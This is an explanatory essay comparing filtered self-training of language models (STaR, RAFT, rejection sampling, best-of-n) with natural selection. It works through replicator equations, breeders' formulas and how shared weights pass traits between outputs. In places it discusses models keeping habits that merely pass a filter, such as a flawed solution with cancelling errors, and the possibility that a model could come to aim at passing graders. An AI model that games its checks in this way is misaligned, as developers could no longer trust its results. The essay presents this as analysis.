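# Filtered self-training and natural selection: where the comparison holds and where it fails

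## Filtered self-training, natural selection and the lesson about adaptations

Filtered self-training is a method for improving a language model with text the model wrote. The model produces many outputs, and the developers use a rule to discard some and train the model to imitate the rest. Then they repeat the procedure with the improved model. The method suits tasks where a computer can check the outputs with little computation, such as mathematics and programming, and tasks where a second model can score them.

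Filtered self-training looks much like natural selection, in which many variants arise, the environment removes some, and the survivors shape the next generation. If the resemblance goes deep, biology may help explain what such training produces. Some people who write about AI have drawn a lesson from how animals behave. Evolution favoured animals that left many offspring, yet animals don't try to leave many offspring; they look for food, warmth and mates. Similarly, a model trained this way might have habits that pass the filter without having the aim of passing it. How far that inference holds depends on how alike the two processes are.

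### One round of the loop

Suppose developers ask a language model how many minutes pass between 9:40 and 12:15. They have the answer, 155, on file, and they sample eight attempts from the model. The attempts differ because the model gives each possible next word a probability and draws from those probabilities. Five attempts end in a wrong number and three end in 155.

The filter is the rule that decides which outputs to keep, and here it checks only whether the final number is 155. It keeps three attempts, the survivors. The developers then fine-tune the model on the survivors. They adjust its weights, the numerical parameters it uses to compute probabilities, so that each word of those attempts becomes more probable, given the problem and the words before it. The five failures don't contribute to the adjustment. Real runs do this for thousands of problems at once, and one round consists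 of sampling, filtering and training.

The attempts that pass the filter need not be equally good. One might count 20 minutes to ten o'clock and then 135 more. Another might convert both times to minutes past midnight and subtract 580 from 735. A third might take the first stretch as 30 minutes and the second as 125, making two ten-minute errors that cancel. The filter compares only final answers, so the flawed attempt enters the training data just like the sound ones. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) explicitly assume that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that leads to a wrong one. That is surely true on average, which is all the method needs to work.

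Each round changes the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output for each prompt. The same weights produce every output, so training on three answers to a question about clock times also slightly changes what the model writes for other prompts.

The loop has gone under several names. In expert iteration, which inspired STaR, a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate a slower and stronger "expert", and the improved apprentice then takes the expert's place. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) keeps the written-out reasoning that ends in a correct answer, fine-tunes the model on it and repeats. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a version in which the model gives K responses to each prompt and the developers keep the one that scores highest with a reward model, a second network that estimates how much people would like a response. *Exploring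 Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST, which splits each round into a "Grow" step that samples a large dataset from the current policy and "Improve" steps, several of which can reuse that dataset.

STaR and RAFT start each round of training from different weights. STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) uses the latest model to write new reasoning, but trains the original pretrained model on it each time to avoid overfitting. RAFT (Dong and colleagues) fine-tunes the weights from the previous round. This choice determines whether anything besides the text that survived filtering passes from one round to the next.

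Strong early results made the method popular. Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and reached 72.5% on a multiple-choice test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times the size. Problems on which every attempt failed left no survivors to train on, so they showed the model the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led there, and deleted the hint before training. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes a later variant of ReST that brought significant gains in mathematics and code with little compute compared with pretraining. It still needed people to supply a moderately large set of problems and some way of scoring the answers.

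Developers still use the loop, often under the name "rejection sampling". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" for fitting models to preferences, and reports that successful versions sample 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt. Lambert describes two ways to choose among them, which are to keep the best response to each prompt or to keep the highest-scoring responses from the whole pool. In a worked example with five prompts and four responses to each, ranking the whole pool keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. Whether a response is kept can therefore depend on which other responses it is compared with.

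Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, used filtered self-training to teach a model to shorten mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They started with 145,000 proofs and sampled four shorter versions of each. They kept the shortest version that Lean accepted, provided it cut the length by at least a fifth, and fine-tuned the current model on the results. They did this three times. On a standard benchmark, a single attempt removed 17.6% of a proof's length on average before the first round and 49.0% after the third.

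Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots that takes in images and text, went through a single, much larger round. The developers first used reinforcement learning to make a version that reasoned well, then sampled four attempts per question from it. They kept about a million attempts, selected for a correct answer, a second model's opinion of the reasoning, and agreement among the four. They then trained on these attempts starting from the pretrained weights, because continuing from the reinforcement-learned version would have carried over its narrow range of outputs.

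### Three conditions for natural selection

The most often cited summary of natural selection, from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), gives three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation). Different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

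Lewontin's wording of the heredity condition is slightly too strong because it requires fitness itself, an individual's expected reproductive success, to be heritable, when it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, gives the counterexample. If tall individuals have more offspring in one generation and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects reproduction by then.

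The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so genes are only one possibility. They also do not require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, their proportions will still change if one divides faster. The conditions do not require organisms either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put RNA molecules in a solution with a copying enzyme and the necessary building blocks. Copying errors produced new variants, and when the experimenters added a chemical that slows copying, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1.

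So a training loop can still be called selection even though it works on text. Godfrey-Smith also answers two other objections. Biology attaches no theoretical importance to the distinction between natural and artificial selection, so it doesn't matter that an engineer designs the filter. And selection can act on variation that is already biased in a useful direction, so a language model's attempts don't have to be random, though selection explains less of the outcome when they aren't.

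Godfrey-Smith is stricter on another point: natural selection in the full sense requires reproduction. If a disease kills individuals of type B faster than those of type A, and nobody reproduces in the meantime, the mix of types changes, but this is only culling, which is one part of natural selection. Throwing away five attempts out of eight is culling in this sense. For the loop to be selection in the full sense, the training step must serve as reproduction, and it is not obvious that it does.

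Biology also distinguishes the things that get copied from the things that live and die. A hare's speed affects whether a fox catches it. If the hare escapes and breeds, its young inherit copies of its genes, but its scars and its knowledge of the field disappear when it dies. Richard Dawkins called the copied things replicators and the bodies they build vehicles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that David Hull called the second role the "interactor", meaning whatever interacts with the environment as a cohesive whole, with the result that some replicators leave more copies than others. In the arithmetic example, the filter acts on written attempts, and a set of weights carries over to the next round. It is still an open question whether the attempts are related to the weights as a hare is to its genes.

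### Organisms as executers of adaptations

Selection works by changing which genes are common, so its influence on any particular act is indirect. Building on this, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and that it is a mistake to think of them as maximisers of fitness. Selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to a specific situation. Over many generations it has built mechanisms, and these, together with the individual's current surroundings, cause the behaviour. When somebody salts an egg, then, it is better to ask what mechanism produces the liking for salt, and how that mechanism fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, than to ask how the salt increases that person's fitness.

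A taste for sugar follows the same pattern. For most of human prehistory, calories were scarce and sweet foods were a good source of them. People who liked sweetness ate more of those foods and on average left more children, who inherited the liking. People still have this taste now that chocolate is cheap and plentiful, and following it often harms them. Someone trying to have as many descendants as possible would not eat the way many people now eat.

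Animals can still have goals on this view. Tooby and Cosmides accept that some evolved mechanisms pursue goals, but expect them to be immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They also suggest that a goal like "maximise your fitness" is probably impossible to build into any computational system. The thesis doesn't depend on this claim, which seems too strong, because a person can read a biology textbook and resolve to have as many children as possible, though people rarely do.

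Some biologists have taken the opposite view. Robin Dunbar, quoted in Tooby and Cosmides (1990), *The Past Explains the Present*, suggested that the variety of social behaviour within a species might come from one deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring as possible, applied to different circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides answer with the case of Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and, as adults, showed little sexual interest in one another. The likely cause is a mechanism against incest that treats closeness in the first years of life as a sign of kinship. That sign was reliable among foragers, because the children who grew up together were mostly relatives. In the kibbutz, the mechanism steered people away from suitable partners. A defender of the deep rule can always think of some hidden advantage in the avoidance, but Tooby and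 Cosmides point out that the trouble with such explanations is how easy they are to invent.

A milder objection is that the two descriptions do not compete, because fitness explains why an organism has its mechanisms and the mechanisms explain how it behaves. This is right as far as it goes, and in a stable environment the two descriptions usually predict the same behaviour. When conditions change, they predict different behaviour, and the description of the mechanisms is the better guide. The same applies to predicting what a trained model will do outside the conditions it was trained in.

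The argument about sugar and the kibbutz rests on four premises:

1. **Selection depends only on results.** A gene spreads because its bearers leave more descendants. Two inner mechanisms that lead to the same number of descendants are equal as far as selection goes.
2. **Cheap proxies suffice in the environment where selection happens.** Sweetness went with calories, and a shared infancy went with kinship. An organism that followed the proxy did about as well as one that somehow tracked the real thing, and with less machinery.
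3. **The organism has no concept of fitness.** Our ancestors had no idea of genes or of reproductive success in the abstract, so there was no such idea in their heads for selection to turn into a motive.
4. **The environment later changes.** Confectionery and communal nurseries separated the proxies from what they used to indicate, and people's behaviour went with the proxies.

The change of environment plays a different role from the other three. Without it, organisms would still be executing adaptations, but an observer could hardly tell them from organisms that pursued fitness on purpose. The missing concept of fitness matters in another way, because if our ancestors had understood fitness, selection might have favoured those who wanted it and worked out for themselves how to increase it.

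A language model differs on that last point, because the text it learned from is full of tests, graders and descriptions of how developers train language models. It looks more similar on the first point, since the attempt with the two cancelling slips passed the filter because only the result counted. Which of these features does the filtered loop share with natural selection?

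## How a filter changes the mix of outputs

The filtering step is where the match with natural selection is closest. Take a single prompt, and write p(y) for the probability that the model gives to an output y. Let pass(y) be 1 if the filter keeps y and 0 if it doesn't, and let P(pass) be the share of all outputs that pass. The survivors then have the distribution

q(y) = p(y) · pass(y) / P(pass)

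The filter removes every failing output and raises the share of each passing output by the same factor, 1/P(pass), so any two passing outputs keep the ratio they had before. If the model wrote a sound solution to the clock problem twice as often as the one with two cancelling slips, the filtered set will also contain about twice as many of the sound one.

Breeders call this rule truncation selection. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2023), a set of lecture notes on quantitative genetics, defines it as choosing all individuals whose trait value lies above some threshold. For example, a farmer might breed from every cow that gives more than a set amount of milk. Every cow above the threshold has the same number of calves, however much milk she gives, and cows below it have none. A filter that checks for a correct answer applies the same rule to a trait with only two values, correct and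 incorrect.

Population genetics also has a general equation for how selection changes a mix. Divide a population into types, and let p be one type's share and w its fitness. If each type breeds true, its share in the next generation is

p′ = p · w / mean(w)

This is the discrete replicator equation. Types with above-average fitness grow as a share of the population, and those below average shrink. Replacing w with pass(y) turns mean fitness into P(pass), which gives the formula for the survivors.

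The match is exact, but it is weak evidence that the two processes are alike in other ways, because Bayes' rule has the same form. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matches the population's shares to prior probabilities, fitness to the likelihood of the evidence, and mean fitness to the normalising constant. In those terms, q(y) is the probability of y given that it passed. A doctor who revises a diagnosis after a blood test does the same arithmetic, although the diagnoses are not evolving. The replicator equation is slightly more general than Bayes' rule, since a type's fitness may depend on the rest of the population.

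One of Watkins and Buttkewitz's models of natural selection in *Sex as Gibbs Sampling* (2014) is a form of rejection sampling. The model breeds a child from the current population, accepts it with a probability equal to its fitness, and breeds another if it rejects the first. They concede that this is not strictly accurate biology, but consider it at least as plausible as the selection rules in simpler models of mathematical genetics.

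### Three methods over three rounds

Suppose a model has three ways of answering arithmetic problems. A sound method produces 20% of its outputs, and 90% of those are right. A shortcut that works only on common kinds of problem produces 30%, and 60% of those are right. Guessing produces the other 50%, and 10% of those are right. The filter checks the final answer.

Suppose also that refitting is perfect, though in real training it isn't. In the next round, the model then uses the methods in exactly the proportions found among the survivors. Assume too that it gets new problems each round and that each method's pass rate stays the same.

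Out of 100 attempts, 41 pass the filter: 18 sound ones, 18 shortcuts and 5 guesses. Dividing each count by 41 gives the new mix. Repeating the calculation gives the following percentages.

| | Sound method | Shortcut | Guessing | Outputs that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 30 | 50 | 41 |
| After one round | 44 | 44 | 12 | 67 |
| After two rounds | 59 | 39 | 2 | 77 |
| After three rounds | 69 | 31 | 0.2 | 81 |

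The filter either keeps or discards each attempt, but the methods have graded fitnesses of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 because they differ in how often their attempts pass. Similarly, a farmer may breed only the cows above a cutoff in milk yield, but a gene that adds a little milk only makes a cow somewhat more likely to exceed that cutoff.

The shortcut's share of outputs rises at first and then falls, although its pass rate stays at 60%. The average pass rate starts at 41%, so the shortcut's share grows by nearly half in the first round. It gains that share from guessing, which has mostly disappeared by the end of the round. The average is then 67%, above the shortcut's pass rate, so the shortcut's share starts to shrink.

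A developer who stops early may therefore end up with more of a mediocre habit than at the start. In this example, the shortcut's share is still slightly above its original level after three rounds and falls below it, to 23%, only in the fourth. The ratio of the sound method's share to the shortcut's grows by half in every round, so after ten rounds the split would be about 97.5 to 2.5. But the published runs in the previous section went through one to three rounds of filtering, or a handful, and rarely close to ten.

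With perfect refitting, each round raises the average pass rate by the variance of the methods' pass rates divided by their mean. At the start the variance is 0.107 and the mean is 0.41, so the average rises by 26 points, from 41% to 67%. Progress then slows because the methods that remain as guessing disappears have more similar pass rates. The later rises are about 10 points and then 4.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a related result for a gentler filter. Their motivating example is an image generator that gives users four pictures to choose from, with the chosen pictures ending up in the training data of later models. People don't always pick the best picture, so they model the chance of picking each one as proportional to e^r, where r measures its quality. With a very large number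 of candidates, perfect refitting changes a picture's probability from p to p · e^r / mean(e^r), which is the replicator equation with e^r as fitness. The average of e^r then rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. In the long run, only the pictures with the highest r remain, in the same relative proportions as in the first model.

### Keeping the best of n

Developers can keep the best of n outputs for each prompt, as in RAFT, instead of setting a pass mark. An output is then kept if it outscores n − 1 others from the same model. If it scores higher than a share u of the model's outputs, its chance of outscoring all n − 1 is u^(n−1). This selection therefore multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1), a formula that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives for continuous scores. With n = 4, an output at the top becomes four times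 as common, one at the 63rd percentile stays about as common as before, and one in the middle becomes half as common.

Within each group of n, this is still truncation selection in which only the best output survives, but the cut-off moves with the population. For example, if the filter keeps the best of four, an output at the 80th percentile doubles in probability in the first round. Perfect refitting then makes the model's outputs better overall, so the same output falls to the 41st percentile and loses nearly three quarters of its share in the second round. The replicator equation covers this case but Bayes' rule doesn't, because the output's fitness depends on the outputs around it.

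A fixed pass mark becomes easier to meet as the model improves. In the example with three methods, the filter discards 59% of outputs in the first round and 23% in the third. Best-of-n discards the same fraction in every round, and it always adds the best attempt to the training data, even if all four are poor. Gu and colleagues guard against this by also requiring a minimum saving of a fifth, which adds a fixed pass mark to best-of-n.

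How far does best-of-n move a model? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the factor by which each output's probability changed and averages its logarithm over the new distribution. For a pass mark, every survivor has the same factor, so the divergence is log(1/P(pass)). For best-of-n the factor is n · u^(n−1), and the average of log u among the winners is −1/n, so the divergence comes to

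log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. These values are only upper bounds on the divergence, although researchers often used the formula as if it were exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, along with the result that the bound is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n tries. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 is better. Sampling more can at most make the model always output 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula also overstates the divergence for a filter that only distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, because all correct answers tie and further attempts add nothing to the selection once one is correct.

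The gain also grows more slowly as n increases. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the best of sixteen averages 1.77, so four times the sampling produces less than twice the gain. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n beats an ordinary output at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 80% for four and 94% for sixteen. With perfect refitting and no ties, two rounds of best-of-four have the same effect as one round of best-of-sixteen, because each output in the second round is already distributed like a best of four. The second round therefore adds only 0.74 standard deviations to the first round's 1.03.

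*Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) describes a filter that accepts each output with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, regardless of the other outputs in its group. The accepted outputs follow exactly the distribution that maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. However, this filter may reject nearly everything. Best-of-n always keeps a fixed fraction, and the paper shows that it maximises the same kind of objective with the scores rescaled.

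### Selection and response

Animal and plant breeders long ago needed to predict how much a round of selection would achieve. Their standard tool is the breeder's equation,

R = h²S

The selection differential S is the average of the chosen parents minus the average of the population. The response R is the offspring's average minus that population average. The heritability h² is the fraction of the parents' advantage that reaches the offspring. If a farmer breeds from cows that give 10 litres more than the herd's average and h² is 0.3, the next generation should give 3 litres more than that average.

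For a normally distributed trait under truncation selection, the fraction kept determines what breeders call the selection intensity, which is S in units of standard deviations. Walsh gives an intensity of 0.80 for keeping the top half, about 1.76 for the top 10% and 2.67 for the top 1%. With a heritability of 0.25, keeping the top 5% moves the average by about half a standard deviation per generation, or about five over ten generations.

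Keeping the top 10% of a large pool is slightly stronger selection than keeping the best of each group of ten, although both keep one output in ten. The outputs kept from the pool average 1.76 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of each ten. The group average is lower because about 35% of groups contain no output from the top 10% overall, and the filter still keeps the best output from each of them.

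With perfect refitting, h² is 1 for a property that the model reproduces exactly, but it is lower for passing, which is partly luck. In the first round of the three-method example, all the survivors passed, against 41% of the outputs they came from, so S is 59 percentage points. The next round's pass rate is 67%, so R is 26 points and R/S is 0.44. The remaining 0.56 comes from luck in individual attempts. A lucky guess passes the filter just as a worked solution does, but it adds more guessing to the next round. Geneticists would call 0.44 the broad-sense heritability, the share of the variation in passing that comes from differences between types. Walsh uses the same quantity to predict the response when a breeder selects among clones. In the example, it falls to 0.29 in the second round and 0.17 in the third, as the methods become more alike and luck explains more of the variation in passing.

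Walsh writes that there can be "lots of selection but no response". A strict filter on a noisy score has this problem because most of the outputs that pass scored well by luck. To check for it, Lambert recommends training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen outputs and comparing the two models. If the model trained on filtered outputs is no better, the scores are not picking out anything useful. Without this comparison, a developer could easily credit the filter with improvements that came from extra training of any kind.

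### Wide margins and failed attempts

All outputs that pass the filter count equally, so an output gains nothing from passing by a wide margin. In Gu and colleagues' filter, a proof that was 25% shorter and one that was 70% shorter each supplied one training example, provided each was the shortest of its group. A method that usually passes by a wide margin still benefits indirectly because fewer of its attempts fail, but a wider margin stops helping once nearly all of them pass.

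Selection can be efficient even when it ignores how far a candidate falls from the cut-off. *Efficiency of truncation selection* (Crow and Kimura, 1979) describes truncation as the most efficient form of directional selection, meaning selection that pushes a trait one way. When Crow and Kimura replaced the sharp cut-off with a fitness that rises gradually over one or two standard deviations of the trait, efficiency fell, but not greatly. Breeders and developers therefore have some freedom in how sharp they make the cut-off.

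Where a developer sets the filter's cutoff can greatly affect the mix of outputs. *Evolution of risk preference is determined by reproduction dynamics* compares a cautious strategy that always earns 10 with a risky one that has the same average but earns 5 or 15 with equal probability. If the best 10% of individuals reproduce, nearly all of them will be risky players who got 15. If the best 75% reproduce, every cautious player does, but the risky players who got 5 do not. The paper warns against a simple rule of thumb because other payoffs give different results. Still, a developer who keeps the best of thirty outputs should expect the filter to somewhat favor erratic styles of answer over steady ones of the same average quality.

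The filter also discards failures, so a rejected output becomes less probable only because probabilities must add up to one. Common forms of reinforcement learning use failures directly. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), for example, the training program compares each output's score with the average for its group and lowers the probability of outputs that score below average.

For a single prompt and one small training step, this difference mostly disappears. *RL2ML* (2026) shows that averaging the adjustments that would make each successful sample more probable estimates the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of P(pass). The same direction most quickly raises the average score on that prompt. Subtracting the group average makes the estimate less noisy but leaves its expected direction unchanged. The methods can still diverge over many steps and many prompts.

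Experiments have given mixed results on whether models learn better when training also uses failed outputs. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), RAFT trained only on correct outputs and still matched or beat more sophisticated methods, including PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) found that GRPO, which does use failures, beat a single round of filtered training on a synthetic counting task by 8 to 11 percentage points, depending on the prompts. Three rounds of filtering closed about 30% of the largest gap. This suggests that some of GRPO's advantage comes from drawing fresh samples from the changing model throughout training, rather than from using failures. The study used one small model and one type of task.

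### Easy and hard prompts

So far the competition has been between outputs for the same prompt, or between methods for similar problems. When prompts vary in difficulty, the developers also have to decide how many surviving outputs each prompt may contribute to the training set.

Suppose the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the developers sample ten attempts at each. On average, nine attempts at the easy problem pass and one at the hard problem does. If the developers pool everything that passed, the easy problem supplies 90% of the training data. The replicator equation applies again, with prompts as the types. A prompt's share of the data is its share of the attempts, times its pass rate, divided by the average pass rate. But the developers usually start each round from the original list of prompts, so the prompts' shares do not compound as the methods'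 shares do.

The bias is large in practice. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used training set built by sampling equally for every problem and discarding wrong answers. The hardest of the five difficulty levels contained the most problems, but 51.1% of those problems had no surviving answer, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the samples. A model may also have almost nothing left to learn from many easy prompts. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) reports that a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model nearly always solved about 40% of the problems in one dataset and nearly always failed on about 18%. When every attempt at a prompt passes, the filter removes nothing, but pooling the surviving answers gives such prompts the greatest weight.

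As a remedy, Tong and colleagues kept sampling until each problem had 40 correct answers or they reached a limit on attempts. In a second version, they collected more answers for harder problems. Models trained on the resulting datasets did better across six mathematics benchmarks than models trained on the usual kind of dataset, with about 590,000 examples in each.

Population geneticists have studied the same choice under the names hard and soft selection. *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation* gives formulas for both in a species living in many separate patches, some rich and some poor. Under hard selection, each patch contributes to future generations in proportion to its growth, so rich patches dominate. Under soft selection, every patch contributes the same amount, however well its inhabitants did. If patches correspond to prompts and growth to pass rates,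 hard selection corresponds to pooling and soft selection to keeping a fixed number per prompt.

Other biologists distinguish hard from soft selection by whether individuals compete with each other. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* defines selection as hard when fitness depends on how an individual measures up to a standard set by the environment, and soft when individuals compete for a limited number of places. A large body might help an animal keep warm, which is hard selection, or win fights over territory, which is soft. Keeping every correct answer is hard selection in both senses, and keeping the best answer to each prompt is soft in both. Tong and colleagues' scheme is mixed because it has a fixed standard for passing but an equal quota for each problem.

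Plant breeders use quotas because a plant may yield well from good soil rather than good genes. Walsh describes a method from 1961 called stratified mass selection, in which the breeder divides a field into blocks and takes the best plants from each. Plants within a block share similar soil, so their differences in yield reflect their genes more closely. Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the effect of difficulty in the same way. This matters most when a reward model gives the scores, because when answers to different prompts are pooled, the highest scores may go to answers to the easiest prompts.

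The choice also changes what training maximises, at least in its first small step. Pooling survivors raises the average pass rate over all prompts, while giving each prompt equal weight raises the average logarithm of the pass rate. On the logarithmic scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on the average score neglects harder prompts because it doesn't weight gains this way, and corrects this by dividing by each prompt's average score.

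Weighting prompts equally cannot help a prompt when none of its outputs pass the filter. If the model makes ten attempts at a problem it solves 10% of the time, all ten fail in 35% of cases. At a 1% success rate, all ten fail in 90%. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *SERA* that hard prompts therefore still get too little weight when every prompt gets the same number of attempts, so they divide the sampling budget unevenly. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a simpler method, sampling once for every problem and then again only for those with no correct answer.

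## What a surviving output passes on: heredity through shared weights

The example with three methods assumed perfect refitting, in which the model's next outputs match the survivors in kind and proportion. That assumption makes a survivor look like a parent with offspring. In real training, nothing copies the survivors. A survivor influences later outputs only through the changes that training on it made to the weights. The developers could delete every survivor after a round of training without changing the next round's outputs, because the model generates them from its weights. Heredity in the loop therefore depends on how a weight change made for one text affects the probability of others.

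### How training on one text changes the others

Let π(y) stand for the probability that the policy gives to an output y after y's prompt. The gradient ∇log π(y) is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which log π(y) rises as that weight increases. A training step adds up the gradients of the survivors, multiplies the total by a small number η, the learning rate, and adds the result to the weights. If the step is small, the log-probability of any output y′ changes by about

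Δ log π(y′) ≈ η · Σ ⟨∇log π(y′), ∇log π(y)⟩

where the sum runs over the survivors y. The angle brackets denote the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the same weights raise both outputs, training on y makes y′ more probable. If the weights that raise y lower y′, it makes y′ less probable. The output y′ can answer a different prompt, and the model need never have produced it.

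Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, used this kind of analysis to study how training a language model on some examples changes its predictions on others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their formula for a single token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step. The formula splits the effect into three factors. One is the gap between the model's prediction and the training text, so a survivor that the model already wrote almost every time hardly changes the weights. Another is how much the training prompt and the affected prompt depend on the same weights. The third keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

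*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that, to first order, training on one example influences a second as much as training on the second would influence the first. Biological inheritance has no such symmetry, since a calf does not alter its mother's genes.

Unlike a network, a lookup table would store a separate row of adjustable scores for each prompt, with one score per possible output. Answers to different prompts would share no weights, so the inner product of their gradients would be zero, and training on a surviving output would change only the row for its prompt. The replicator calculation would then apply to each prompt separately.

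Suppose a model can either write out its working or give a bare answer. One weight adds to the log-odds of written working only on a problem about clock times, another does so only on a problem about shopping, and a third, shared weight does so on every prompt. All the weights start at zero, so the model writes out its working half the time. A worked answer to the clock problem passes the filter, and the developers take one training step on it with η = 0.4.

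The gradient of that answer is 0.5 for the clock weight and 0.5 for the shared weight. For a worked answer to the shopping problem, it is 0.5 for the shopping weight and 0.5 for the shared weight. The two gradients overlap only in the shared weight, so their inner product is 0.25, and the rule predicts a rise of 0.1 in log-probability. The exact results are below, in percent, along with those for a yes-or-no question.

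| | Before | After, lookup table | After, with shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answer to the clock problem | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Worked answer to the shopping problem | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| One-word answer to the yes-or-no question | 50 | 50 | 45 |

The model's answers to the shopping problem changed even though none of them passed the filter. One-word answers became rarer because the shared weight makes written working more likely on every prompt, including those where nobody wants it.

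Experiments on real models have found large effects of both kinds. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) trained a model on a single mathematics problem, and its scores rose in every subject area of a standard test. For some training problems, much of the gain may have come from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format, which is the sort of habit that would carry over to every prompt. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), a model trained only on mathematics improved from 9% to 21% on puzzles, but its coding score fell from 67% to 30%. Both studies used reinforcement learning rather than imitation of survivors, but a model's outputs share weights under either method.

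The rule is accurate only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights do. Ren and Sutherland found that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. But *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly assumed, without measuring it, that fine-tuned models stay close enough to their starting point for such approximations to hold. The rule therefore predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

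### What the survivors add up to

Each survivor pushes the weights towards everything about itself, including its method, its wording and its layout. The filter may have checked only the final number. To see what remains when many survivors push at once, start from the probability of passing, P(pass), which is the sum of π(y) over all outputs that pass. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y),

∇log P(pass) = ∇P(pass) / P(pass) = Σ [π(y) / P(pass)] · ∇log π(y)

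with the sum over passing outputs. The fraction in square brackets is the share of y among the survivors. The right-hand side is therefore the average gradient of a survivor, and imitating survivors moves the weights, on average, in the direction that raises log P(pass) fastest. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give this derivation, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proves the same identity.

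If the filter keeps everything, P(pass) is 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient is zero. A model that imitates a fair sample of its own outputs has no tendency to change in any direction. In the small example, half the clock answers push the shared weight up by 0.5 and the other half push it down by the same amount, so the pushes cancel.

Now suppose worked answers to the clock problem pass 90% of the time and bare answers 50%. Worked answers then make up 64% of the survivors, and the average push on the shared weight is 0.14 upwards. The habit of writing out working grows because worked answers pass more often. If a habit is equally common among passing and failing outputs, the direct pushes for and against it cancel on average. The habit can still change, either because it depends on the same weights as something that affects passing or because the pushes never cancel perfectly in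 a finite sample.

Prompts with no survivors add nothing to the training data. Davis and Recht conclude that fine-tuning on correct answers cannot make progress unless the base model already gets some right. But the model can still improve on an individual prompt that has no survivors, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on survivors from easier problems can raise the pass rate on a hard one until it produces survivors of its own.

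The identity requires that the survivors come from the same weights the developers are about to adjust. In practice, this is often true only for the first step, because developers usually sample a large batch, then take many steps on it and may go through the same texts several times. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that training only on successes from a fixed source fits the model to a fixed target distribution. In the three-method example, even a model that fit the first round's survivors perfectly would pass only 67% of the time on new problems. Drawing new samples after every step would keep raising the pass rate.

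*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes the same point with an inequality. Let u be the factor by which training has changed the probability of an output. The new pass rate is the average of u over the original model's outputs, counting failures as zero. Imitating the original survivors maximises the same average with 1 + log u in place of u. 1 + log u is never larger than u, and the two are equal only when u = 1. The two objectives therefore agree before training starts and diverge as the model moves away from the original. With many passes over a small set, the model may also memorise particular texts.

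The identity fails from the first step when training restarts from the original model, as in STaR, because the surviving outputs come from the latest model and not from the weights being trained. Even without a filter, the average update would not be zero, because it would move the original model towards the latest one.

### Breeding the dogs that sit

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, compared reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the dogs that do and killing the others. After enough generations, this produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. Ringer was arguing against the idea that a model receives reward and learns to want more of it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward to adjust the weights, and the model never receives it as input.

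This also describes filtered self-training well. The surviving outputs are ordinary text, and the training program doesn't need to label them as having passed the filter.

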